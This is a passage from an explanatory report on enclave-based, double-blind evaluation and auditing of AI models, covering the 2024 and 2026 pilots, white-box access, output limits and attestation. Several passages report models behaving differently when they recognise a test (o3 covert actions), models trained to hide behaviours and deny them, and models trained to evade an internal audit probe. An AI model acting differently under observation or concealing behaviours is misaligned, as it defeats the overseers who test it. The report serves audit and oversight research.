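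The regulator could publish its scoring script and keep just the prompts secret, so that only the developer's code would need redacting. This seems better for a public body, which may have to explain its method anyway. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe a system from TikTok in which both sides agree on an evaluation script before it runs in an enclave. The signed result includes hashes of the model and the script, so the recipient can check which script produced the score. The system is meant for companies that want to prove a claim about a model, and Sun and Choi do not discuss secret tests.

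### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried the approach with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, using GPT-2 and public biology questions in place of real secrets. The test had only five questions, from a dataset called CAMEL-bio (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

Each organisation kept its real and mock material on its own server. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. Reviewers at both organisations read and signed all the code without seeing the other side's data, and a shared log recorded every action. Only the researcher who started the run received the result.

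Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 percent. Beers and Toner give a figure of under two hours for the same trial, which presumably covers more of the preparation. The team also meant to measure how long each organisation's internal approvals took, but the report gives no figure, and they could easily have been the longest part.

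The trial exposed the model's architecture, as Bucknall and colleagues noted, and left other problems unsolved. The team expected that larger groups of GPUs could leak information through the timing of their communication. Participants also found the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

OpenMined's trial used GPT-2, a model that gives a company's security staff little reason to object. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial therefore missed the main milestone.

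### The 2026 Gemini pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google announced two pilots in which both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call them the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. "Frontier class" is a generous description of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model used. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates its preview version to 17 June 2025, more than 14 months before the announcement. But its weights were secret, which is what mattered for the pilots.

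Google's partner in the first pilot was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as an action-oriented think tank that promotes auditing of frontier AI and does not mainly aim to be an auditor itself.

The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), the benchmark's first version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons holds further sets in reserve so it can replace prompts over time. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, an independent framework. Longevity means how long a benchmark stays useful before models learn or outgrow it. The median score for the 26 benchmarks compared was 5.

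For the pilot, MLCommons supplied reserve prompts that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and most members of the MLCommons working groups had not seen the prompts.

The test ran in Google Cloud on a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and one H100. Google sent the weights into the enclave, where Google's server software ran the model. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged. AILuminate normally uses machine evaluators, which MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* lists among the benchmark's requirements.

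The design gave the two sides the following access.

| Material | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Inference code | Yes | Only part |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |

Readers can also infer something about the model's size from the published description of the hardware. If all the weights were in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, the model has fewer than 80 billion weights at one byte each, or 40 billion at two bytes each. Google evidently did not mind revealing this, but a developer that wants to hide its model's size would have to rent a larger machine than it needs or keep the hardware secret too.

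In the second pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined says the same secrecy applied, so the institute could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Trask and colleagues say much less about this pilot, although it is closer to a regulatory inspection because a public institute tested a foreign company's model.

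Google's account, OpenMined's account and the joint technical report give no scores. The technical report also omits the number of prompts and the running time. Its overhead figure of less than 5 percent comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA's engineers, not from the pilots. The pilots therefore show that the organisations could complete such a test, but not how safe the model was.

Publishing overall scores would have revealed almost nothing about the prompts. It would also have been useful to compare the model's results on the reserve prompts with those on older AILuminate prompts of similar difficulty. A much better score on the older prompts would have suggested that the model had seen them in training, which is the problem the method is supposed to solve.

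### Google as developer, host and verifier

The most serious weakness that Trask and colleagues report in the set-up concerns the allow-list, which requires inference code built from open-source operations. Gemini's code also used Google's own operations, and replacing them was too large an engineering job for the project. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the allow-list could not cover all of it. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

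The allow-list failed where AVERI most needed it, because the hidden code handled every prompt in readable form. Other companies will probably have the same problem, since developers write their own routines to speed up large models and have commercial reasons to keep those routines secret.

An inspector could instead isolate the inference server. In the pilot, Google's server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs within one machine. If open-source code around the server blocked every other connection, the server could not send the prompts anywhere else, whatever its hidden routines did. The regulator would then have to review only the code that enforces the block and handles the answers. Timing signals could still get out, so this would work best on a machine that the developer does not operate.

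The other two caveats, mentioned earlier, concern attestation. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services verified the attestation report, so AVERI depended on Google to confirm that Google's machine was protected.

AVERI therefore had to trust Google, the company under test, in several ways. Google could have put a leak in the code that nobody outside the company could read, had its verification service approve an unprotected machine, or tampered with the server in its own data centre. There is no sign that Google did any of this, and it had little reason to cheat in a pilot with an old model. A company would have more to gain from cheating if the result decided whether it could sell its newest model.

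The enclave's protection against accidents is more convincing. Without it, AVERI's prompts would have reached Google in readable form and could have ended up in a training set through routine logging or an employee's carelessness. The enclave meant that a leak would have required a serious bug or a deliberate act. If most contamination is accidental, this is a real improvement on a contract.

Protecting the weights was the easier half of the problem because they never left Google's cloud. The 2024 trial used another company's cloud, but with a public model. Neither trial shows that a developer would send secret weights to a machine it doesn't control, as the medical test would require if the hospital or an independent host owned the machine.

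The technical report is also not an outside assessment, because its 30 authors come from the organisations that took part. Half of the 30 list Google as an affiliation.

### Would the host and the chip maker have to collude?

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave nearly removes the need for trust, because a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break it. The argument is appealing because Intel and NVIDIA have little to gain from helping Google read AVERI's prompts and could lose a lot of business if anyone found out.

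The physical attacks of 2025 undermine this claim, because the researchers extracted Intel's attestation keys without Intel's help. They also worked out secret keys from patterns in the encrypted memory alone, although Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory, because the keys stay inside the chip.

The claim therefore holds only for a host that does not tamper with the hardware and knows of no unfixed flaw to exploit. That describes an honest cloud company with a dishonest administrator fairly well, but not a developer that owns the data centre and wants a particular result.

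If the host and the chip maker are in the same country, its government may be able to order both to cooperate, and their commercial interests would then offer little protection. Isaac and colleagues say that double-blind evaluation lets independent organisations test models without compromising "data sovereignty". But protecting Singapore's prompts depended on an American company's cloud and verification service, and on American chips. The institute may reasonably accept this dependence for test prompts that it can replace. A hospital would have less reason to accept it for patients' medical histories, which can't be replaced.

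### Adding the patient records

The nearest precedent for the hospital's part in the test is MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for evaluating medical AI. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf lets researchers test models on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. This protects patients' privacy, but the model has to go to the hospital, where someone could copy it. MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Google Cloud's Confidential Space, the same enclave service that the Gemini pilots used.

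Imaging models are easier to test than chatbots that give medical advice, because a program can compare the tumour a model outlines on a scan with the one a doctor outlined and return a single number. Judging whether a chatbot's advice is sound usually takes a person or another language model.

In the AVERI pilot, people judged the answers, so the full text had to leave the enclave. The same arrangement would be a problem in the medical test, because if a prompt contains a patient's age, illness and medicines, the answer will often repeat them. A regulator abroad that reads the answers has then received part of the patient's record, even if the answers were encrypted on the way.

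The hospital's own doctors could mark the answers on its premises, using the regulator's marking guide. The records would stay where they are, but the doctors would see the regulator's questions, and the regulator would depend on their judgment. Alternatively, a second language model could mark the answers inside the enclave and release only totals. This keeps both the questions and the records secret, but the regulator then has to trust a model whose mistakes it cannot see.

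The automated judge seems the better choice if the regulator tests it first. The regulator's experts could mark a few hundred answers about invented patients and compare their marks with the judge's. If the two disagree too often, the regulator can improve the judge before anyone uploads a real record. The hospital should also refuse to release totals for very small groups, since a score for the only patient with a rare disease is information about that patient.

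The judge model needs its own approval and its own GPU memory. If the two models do not fit together, the enclave can encrypt and save the answers, remove the first model and load the judge. The regulator could choose a judge with public weights and open inference code, so that the developer and the hospital could inspect it without redaction.

### Legal agreements and code review

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the coordination needed for legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead. In the 2024 trial, human work took about 96 percent of the recorded time, but the test had only five questions, and a longer one would have spent a larger share on computing. For the 2026 pilots, the team reports "a high level of joint human coordination" but gives no hours or costs.

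A rough estimate for the medical test supports the same conclusion. If each of the three parties assigns two people to the code review for five eight-hour days, the review takes 240 hours and costs $24,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The GPU cost was $1,075, based on the most pessimistic speed measurements and the prices assumed earlier. Legal work would add to these costs, and it grows quickly with the number of parties. Two parties need one agreement, three need up to three, and adding an independent host raises the maximum to six, unless they all sign a single contract.

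But the conclusion holds only for a model that already runs in the available enclave. The same team found it too hard to rebuild Gemini's inference code from open-source parts, and lists multi-GPU clusters for models with trillions of parameters as future work. For the largest models, a regulator would face engineering delays as well as the legal ones.

If a second test uses the same loader and scoring program, the reviewers need to read only the new code. But any update inside the enclave changes the measurement that everyone has approved, and OpenMined lists organisations updating their software at different times among the practical problems it had to solve. The parties should therefore fix one version for the whole test and change it only to repair a security flaw.

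Like the participants in 2024, Trask and colleagues want checks to eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock in a browser. This would help small institutes, but the padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent website can have one too. An inspector would also need to see what the symbol stood for, especially who had verified the machine and whether its firmware was up to date.

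If the developer trusts the tester with its model, most of this work is unnecessary. NIST, the American standards institute, is launching a programme in which developers volunteer models for testing on unseen data in a sequestered environment. This guards against contamination without joint code review, but the developer has to rely on NIST to protect the model. The first three tasks are in image analysis. Developers may be less willing to volunteer a large language model on those terms, because the weights cost far more to produce.

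## Inspecting a model's internals without releasing its weights

The medical test and the Gemini pilots assess a model by its answers. A regulator may also want to examine the computation behind those answers, for instance to check whether the model gives careful advice only when it detects a test. Developers are more reluctant to allow this, because data from the computation could reveal more about the weights than the answers do.

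### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access covers all the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next, and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

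Deeper access is of little use if evaluators don't have enough time to use it. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, uses the same levels and rates how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. It rates the risk of model theft as high for reading a model's internals and medium for asking it questions, since someone can train a copy on the answers. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts and did not consider access by regulators.

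Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, since an attacker could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. That seems too pessimistic for an enclave that runs a temporary copy of the model, because any changes would disappear when the machine shut down and customers would never use the altered copy.

The three levels describe what an evaluator can see, but in an enclave the evaluator's program can read every activation while the evaluator receives only a score. The parties must therefore agree separately on what the program may read and what may leave the machine.

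### Questions that need internals

Suppose the developer says it has removed all knowledge of how to make a certain toxin from its medical model. If it used a prompt instruction or an output filter, the weights are unchanged and anyone who holds them can recover the information immediately, as *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If it retrained the model, the model may no longer mention the toxin in its answers but still contain traces of the knowledge.

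The same paper gives a way to measure this. Let L be the model's error on the removed material, from 0 (perfect recall) to 1. The removal is α-effective and β-robust if

L(before the audit) ≥ α, and some audit method achieves L(after the audit) ≤ β.

If an error of 0.9 falls to 0.2 after a little retraining, most of the knowledge was still there. The definition requires only that some method succeeds, so a regulator that tries five methods without success has not shown that the knowledge is gone.

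Internal measurements can indicate whether a model retains knowledge that its developer claims to have removed. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests whether copying activations from one run of a model into another restores the removed knowledge. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack afterwards, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) studied 398 models and found that an internal score predicted how quickly a model would relearn removed material, but not which items would come back. Such a score could give the regulator reason to doubt the developer's claim, but the regulator would have to retrain a copy in the enclave to find out whether knowledge of the toxin would return.

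Access to internals also matters when a model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3, which an ordinary API does not allow. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

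The reasoning text also misses many signs that a model recognizes a test. Apollo Research reports that in Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, such signs appeared at a rate of 0.8 percent in the written reasoning and 6.5 percent in the activations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

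For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's internal readouts linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43 percent of audit transcripts. This figure uses a different measure, so it doesn't show a rise from 6.5 percent. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. A regulator could measure this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's activations during a run. The regulator would suppress the signal for "this is a test", repeat the same medical questions and compare the advice.

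White-box tools do not always outperform black-box ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny them. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The investigator did best, at 58.0 percent, with a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as raw text. White-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

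These results come from behaviours that researchers had implanted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that helps in such tests may not help with behaviours that arise naturally. Still, a regulator looking for an unknown problem should probably begin with black-box methods that need few resources, including some that a commercial API may not offer, such as raw text completion. It can reserve inspection of the internals for narrower questions, such as whether the toxin knowledge is still in the model.

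### What Pour Demain designed and what has run

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an ICML 2026 paper, presents a design from Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. The design combines an enclave, a standard interface that provides the model's internal signals without its raw weights, and a controlled exit for results.

The planned signals include activations, steering, input gradients and expert routing (which of a model's specialised parts handle each token). In the medical test, the regulator's program might request the activations at layer 20 for 500 questions. The interface would check that the parties had agreed to such requests, then pass the activations to the program. The program would apply a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern such as the model's awareness that it is being tested. Only the resulting score would go to the exit, which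 would check it against the agreed rules.

The paper describes three deployment layouts that place trust in different parties, so that more developers will agree to take part. As in the medical test, whoever owns the machine has physical access to the other parties' secrets, which here include the regulator's probes.

A trial build ran on Tinfoil's platform, which hosts software in enclaves. The build used GLM-5.1, a model with public weights and about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). The build read the model's activations with *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from AISI.

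| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Large model in a multi-GPU enclave | Run with GLM-5.1 |
| Copying out activations | Run with *vLLM-Lens* |
| Expert routing and input gradients | Designed; *vLLM-Lens* works only with the activations passed between layers |
| Access and exit rules | Demonstrated, with no reported test against a hostile evaluator |
| Inspection of a developer's secret model | Not part of the trial |

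The ICML paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production but says that the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested. The trial partly addresses this. The links between its GPUs were probably unencrypted, as they are in NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for the H200.

Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 percent in normal use and by 33.4 percent with the inspection tool attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma trace the difference to CUDA Graphs, a shortcut that normally lets the GPU record the hundreds of operations needed for a token and replay them on a single instruction. The tool's code can't run during a replay, so the CPU has to send each operation separately, and the encrypted link delays each one.

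The tool slows the model far more than the enclave does. In another set of timings, apparently for a different model, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as normal, with both the tool and confidential mode. A test that needs 100 GPU-hours in normal use would therefore take about 487 and cost about $1,950 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. This is still cheap for a regulator, and the tool's developers could reduce the cost by keeping the shortcut for layers nobody is inspecting.

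### How much could leave with the results

The developer's main fear is an evaluation program that secretly copies out the weights. Limiting the size of the program's output limits how much it can leak, however the program is written. An output of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ different values, so it can't convey more than B bits of information about the weights.

A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, contains

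8,000,000,000 × 16 = 128,000,000,000 bits.

If the regulator receives ten scores of ten bits each, the output is 100 bits, enough to smuggle out about six of the 8 billion weights. An activation vector is much larger. If each layer of the model passes on 4,096 numbers per token, at 16 bits each, one vector contains

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

and about two million vectors (128,000,000,000 / 65,536 = 1,953,125) are as large as the whole model.

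An inspection could easily export two million vectors, which is about the size of the model's weights. A thousand answers of 200 tokens each produce 200,000 vectors at a single layer, or a tenth of that size. If the model has 32 layers and the regulator exports all of them, the total is 6.4 million vectors, more than three times the size of the weights. A thief might also accept a less precise copy, which at four bits per weight would fit into fewer than 500,000 vectors.

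In the worst case, hostile code fills the vectors with weights and labels them as activations. Genuine activations reveal far less about the weights, because each number combines the input with a very large number of weights, and many different sets of weights would give the same result. Vectors from similar texts also largely repeat one another. Someone with enough genuine activations could train an imitation of the model on them, but could not read the weights directly from them.

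The two cases are hard to distinguish at the exit because both look like long lists of numbers. They can be distinguished at the interface if it produces the vectors itself and the regulator's program can't reach the weights. *vLLM-Lens* copies activations with small pieces of Python code. A regulator free to supply such code could presumably read the weights too, so the developer should insist on a fixed set of requests.

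Counting bits also ignores how valuable each bit is. Some developers treat their model's width as a trade secret, but a width of 4,096 fits in 13 bits, and the length of a single exported vector reveals it. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive, and Trask and colleagues list hiding the architecture as future work. The ceiling also covers only the official output channel, so the parties have to deal with timing and other side channels separately.

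### Controls on what leaves the enclave

The exit can apply several kinds of egress control, and each makes the regulator's evidence weaker in a different way.

| Control | What it limits | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Release of single answers, vectors or patient details | Examples that would show why the model failed |
| Output budget | Bulk copying of weights | Further questions once it has used up the budget |
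| Rounding | Secrets hidden in the last digits | Small differences between versions of a model |
| Added noise | Conclusions about one patient | Certainty near a pass mark, and results for small groups |
| Human review | Leaks that no rule foresaw | Independence, if the developer does the reviewing |
| Delay | Attacks that build each request on the last result | Quick follow-up of a surprising result |

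The limit on output has to cover the whole inspection, because a thousand harmless-looking runs of 100 bits each add up to 100,000 bits. With a total limit of 10,000 bits, the regulator could receive ten scores from each of a hundred runs, while a hostile program could smuggle out at most 625 of the 8 billion weights, too few to rebuild the model. A total limit seems the best protection for the weights, since it barely restricts the regulator and doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

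Rounding the scores lets more of them fit within the budget. If each score has 16 possible values instead of 1,024, ten scores use 40 bits instead of 100. But on a scale of 0 to 100, each step is then more than six points wide, so an improvement from 82 to 86 might not show.

Noise suits the patient records better than the weights. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a published result. A program M meets it with parameter ε if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

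Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one patient's record can make any given result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The usual method adds random noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the result.

Suppose the regulator wants to know what share of the hospital's patients received unsafe advice from the model. With 1,000 patients, one record changes the share by at most 0.1 percentage points, so at ε = 0.1 the average noise is one percentage point. If the limit is 5 percent and the published result is 4.5 percent, the regulator can't be sure the model passed. With 20 patients, the average noise is 50 percentage points, which makes the result useless. The values of ε also add up, so ten such results about the same patients could weaken the privacy guarantee to ε = 1.

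The weights don't fit this definition well, because they are not one record among many. Every score depends on the whole model, so noise strong enough to hide the model's influence would also hide what the regulator wants to measure.

A human reviewer could notice a patient's name in a table of results but would miss weights encoded in the digits of the scores. Before the run, the developer should approve the rules for what may leave the enclave, as it does the code, and it should take no part in reviewing the results. The hospital can review anything that might identify a patient.

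Aggregation causes more difficulty than the other controls if the developer disputes the finding. A regulator that has only a toxin score of 71 can't show anyone the answers and activations behind it. The parties could let the enclave store these in encrypted form, with a key that both sides must use together, and decrypt them only in a dispute. They would have to agree on this before the test, since the developer would have no reason to agree afterwards.

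### When results and logs reveal the test

The developer can also learn too much. If it receives the score for every question, it can work out what the regulator considers dangerous. A log of requests may reveal even more. If an entry shows that the regulator applied a probe at layer 20 to questions about a toxin, the developer learns which layer and topic the regulator is examining, and the probe itself describes what the regulator is searching for.

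A leaked probe could do more harm than a leaked test question. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, researchers trained models to lower a score computed from their internals. The score improved, but the models recovered the removed knowledge more easily after an attack, so the training had taught them to evade the audit. A developer that knew the regulator's probe could get the same result, even unintentionally, by using it as a training target.

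This is harder to control when investigators work interactively. *INTCC* (2026), a framework for interactive confidential computing, considers users who send new commands to an enclave after launch. These users can misuse permitted commands without breaking the enclave, which is a reason to record every command. But anyone who checks readable records can steal the user's methods. In the medical test, the developer wants the record of the regulator's commands, which the regulator wants to keep secret.

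The enclave could check each command against the rules automatically and show the developer only the number of requests of each permitted type and the bits used so far. The full log could stay encrypted under the regulator's key, while the developer holds a hash of it so that the regulator could not alter the log undetected. The regulator should also change its probes between inspections, as it would its questions.

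### Developers' objections and evaluators' replies

Developers worry, among other things, that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and that a version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, separation of duties and supervised rooms. An enclave adds to these measures by letting evaluators test a model's internals without seeing them, so they have less to remember and pass on.

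Developers also worry about staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a single contact person at the company, but neither would reduce the engineering work. The trial with GLM-5.1 used open-source serving software that the inspection tool already supported. Google's server for Gemini contained private operations that the pilot team could not replace, and someone would have to build the same hooks into such a server before a regulator could read its activations. This extra engineering is probably the best practical argument against requiring white-box access for every release.

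The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems much better. That view is compatible with Apollo Research's proposal that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators use, unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals for recognizing tests when it tested Mythos Preview, so it already has the engineering for that method.

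*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a settled academic view that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible, but it notes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place. Equal access would help to close that gap at companies that already study their models' internals, but it would do nothing at companies that never study them, and those are the companies regulators should worry about most.

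## Showing that the audited model is the one in use

If the developer's medical model passes the regulator's test, the regulator knows only how one set of weights behaved on one machine for a few days. The developer could still sell a different model under the same name, perhaps because it costs less to run. It could also run untested models on other machines that produce no enclave reports.

Anthropic points out that someone who queries a model today cannot check which model answered. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the text on its way back, and customers cannot reliably detect either from the quality of the answers.

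The measurement from the test does not identify the model either. In the design described earlier, the enclave's program is a generic loader that receives the weights after it starts, so a measurement beginning 9c41 would be the same for any model. To connect the test to a product, the loader also has to hash the weights and include that hash in a signed report.

### From the audit to a user's answer

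*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for showing that the audited model is the one in use. The procedure has three steps, each carried out in a separate enclave. It uses a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes or deletions.

1. **Preparation.** This optional step compresses the model to fit the test hardware. The developer checks the enclave's report and sends the encrypted weights. The enclave compresses them, hashes both versions and returns the compressed one in encrypted form. It then publishes a signed report in the log that links the two hashes.
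2. **Audit.** The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It produces one overall score and publishes a signed report in the log.
3. **Service.** A third enclave downloads the earlier reports and includes them in its own. If the model that the developer loads does not match the hash in the log, the enclave shuts down. A user checks the report, sends an encrypted prompt, and receives the answer with a signed report of its own.

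Write h for the hash function, M for the full model, M′ for the compressed one, T for the test, R for the score, p for a prompt and x for the answer. The three reports then sign

(h(M), h(M′)), (h(M′), h(T), R) and (h(M), p, x, R).

The last report goes only to the user, because it contains the prompt and the answer. It does not include the hash of the test, which the user can look up in the log.

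In the paper's pseudocode, unlike its main text, the audit report covers only the two hashes, and the enclave publishes the score separately. Implementers should put the score inside the signed report, because otherwise someone could publish a false score beside a genuine report.

If the medical model gave a patient dangerous advice, the patient could use the report to prove to the regulator which model gave it and what score that model had received. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use in court after an accident with a self-driving car. The procedure would also catch honest mistakes, such as a developer deploying the wrong version.

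### What the prototype cost

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run only on CPUs. Amazon supplies the protection and operates the servers, so users have to trust one company for both. The team ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, news summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, it also ran the compressed model on an unprotected CPU and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

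| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| CPU without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper states that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but its own prices give a higher figure:

5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48.

The ratio of the unprotected CPU to the GPU is 21.7 (2.61 / 0.12). The enclave adds a further factor of 2.2, mostly because it needs a larger rented machine. The enclave slowed the CPU by only about 10 percent.

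An audit is cheap even at 48 times the price. A thousand answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost $11.60, compared with 17 minutes and $0.24 on the GPU. The slowdown matters more in the service step, where a customer would wait almost two minutes for each answer.

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with confidential mode could cut the overhead to about five times. Later measurements show less overhead, as even the worst throughput loss cited above, 62.8 percent, is a slowdown by a factor of 2.7.

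### Testing a compressed copy

The procedure lets a developer audit the compressed model and then serve the full model with the compressed model's audit score. The preparation report shows that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

In the prototype, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 58.9 percent for the 16-bit model on the GPU. Its summaries were also less similar to the reference summaries, scoring 0.47 against 0.58. Some of the difference comes from settings other than compression, such as how much text the model could read at once. When the team varied only the compression, accuracy on valid answers was 56.2 percent at 4 bits and 57.5 percent at 8 bits.

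The number of toxic replies is more relevant to safety. The model gave 10 in 500 at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that compression may have little effect on toxicity. But with 12 toxic replies in 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.1 percent, so one version could be considerably worse than another without the test showing it. Versions with similar totals can also fail in different ways. For example, a compressed medical model might get as many questions wrong as the full one, but about different drugs.

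A dishonest developer might even train a model whose bad behaviour disappears when the weights are rounded. The regulator should therefore test the version that customers use, and GPU enclaves now make this possible for many models. If the full model does not fit in the enclave, the regulator could run some of the questions on both the full and rounded versions and compare their answers to each question.

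### The parts of a service outside the weights

The answer a customer gets also depends on the system prompt (the instructions the developer puts before every conversation), filters, retrieved documents and outside tools. The developer can change all of these without changing the hash of the weights.

| What changes | Effect on a medical answer | What the signed report should add |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model stops advising people to see a doctor | A hash of the system prompt |
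| Output filter | A dangerous dose gets through | A hash of the filter and its settings |
| Retrieved documents | The model relies on a withdrawn guideline | A hash of the documents it received |
| Outside tool | A drug database returns a different answer | The tool's reply, signed by its operator |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record of this kind for agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The enclave signs a record that links the original application, the cleaned-up text the model received, the model, the scoring rules and the output. Bicakci also reports that a confidential inference service on Microsoft's Azure has a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. A medical regulator could ask for a similar policy and approve the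 whole configuration.

Retrieval and tools are harder to cover. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. All four offered ways to trace an answer to its sources, but the model wrote the citations itself, and none of the companies bound the answer to the documents cryptographically. Anthropic and Google signed some of a model's intermediate reasoning, and Google also signed tool calls. These signatures let the provider detect tampering but do not give outsiders independent proof of where the material came from.

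Frequent updates cause a different problem, because any change to the weights produces a new hash and the old audit no longer applies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both verifiable audits and the verification of dynamic systems as open problems. The regulator could repeat its test automatically for each new version, reusing its prompts because the developer never sees them. At the $432 to $1,075 per run estimated earlier, weekly tests would cost about $22,000 to $56,000 a year in computing.

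A developer that gets a score for every version can keep submitting versions until one does well, as happened with the 27 private models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The regulator could limit the number of attempts and tell the developer only whether a version passed. It should also hold back some questions for occasional surprise tests.

### Services that already publish measurements

A customer using an ordinary API is given a model's name but can't check that the named model is the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their system with that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on Apple's own servers and lets outsiders inspect its software.

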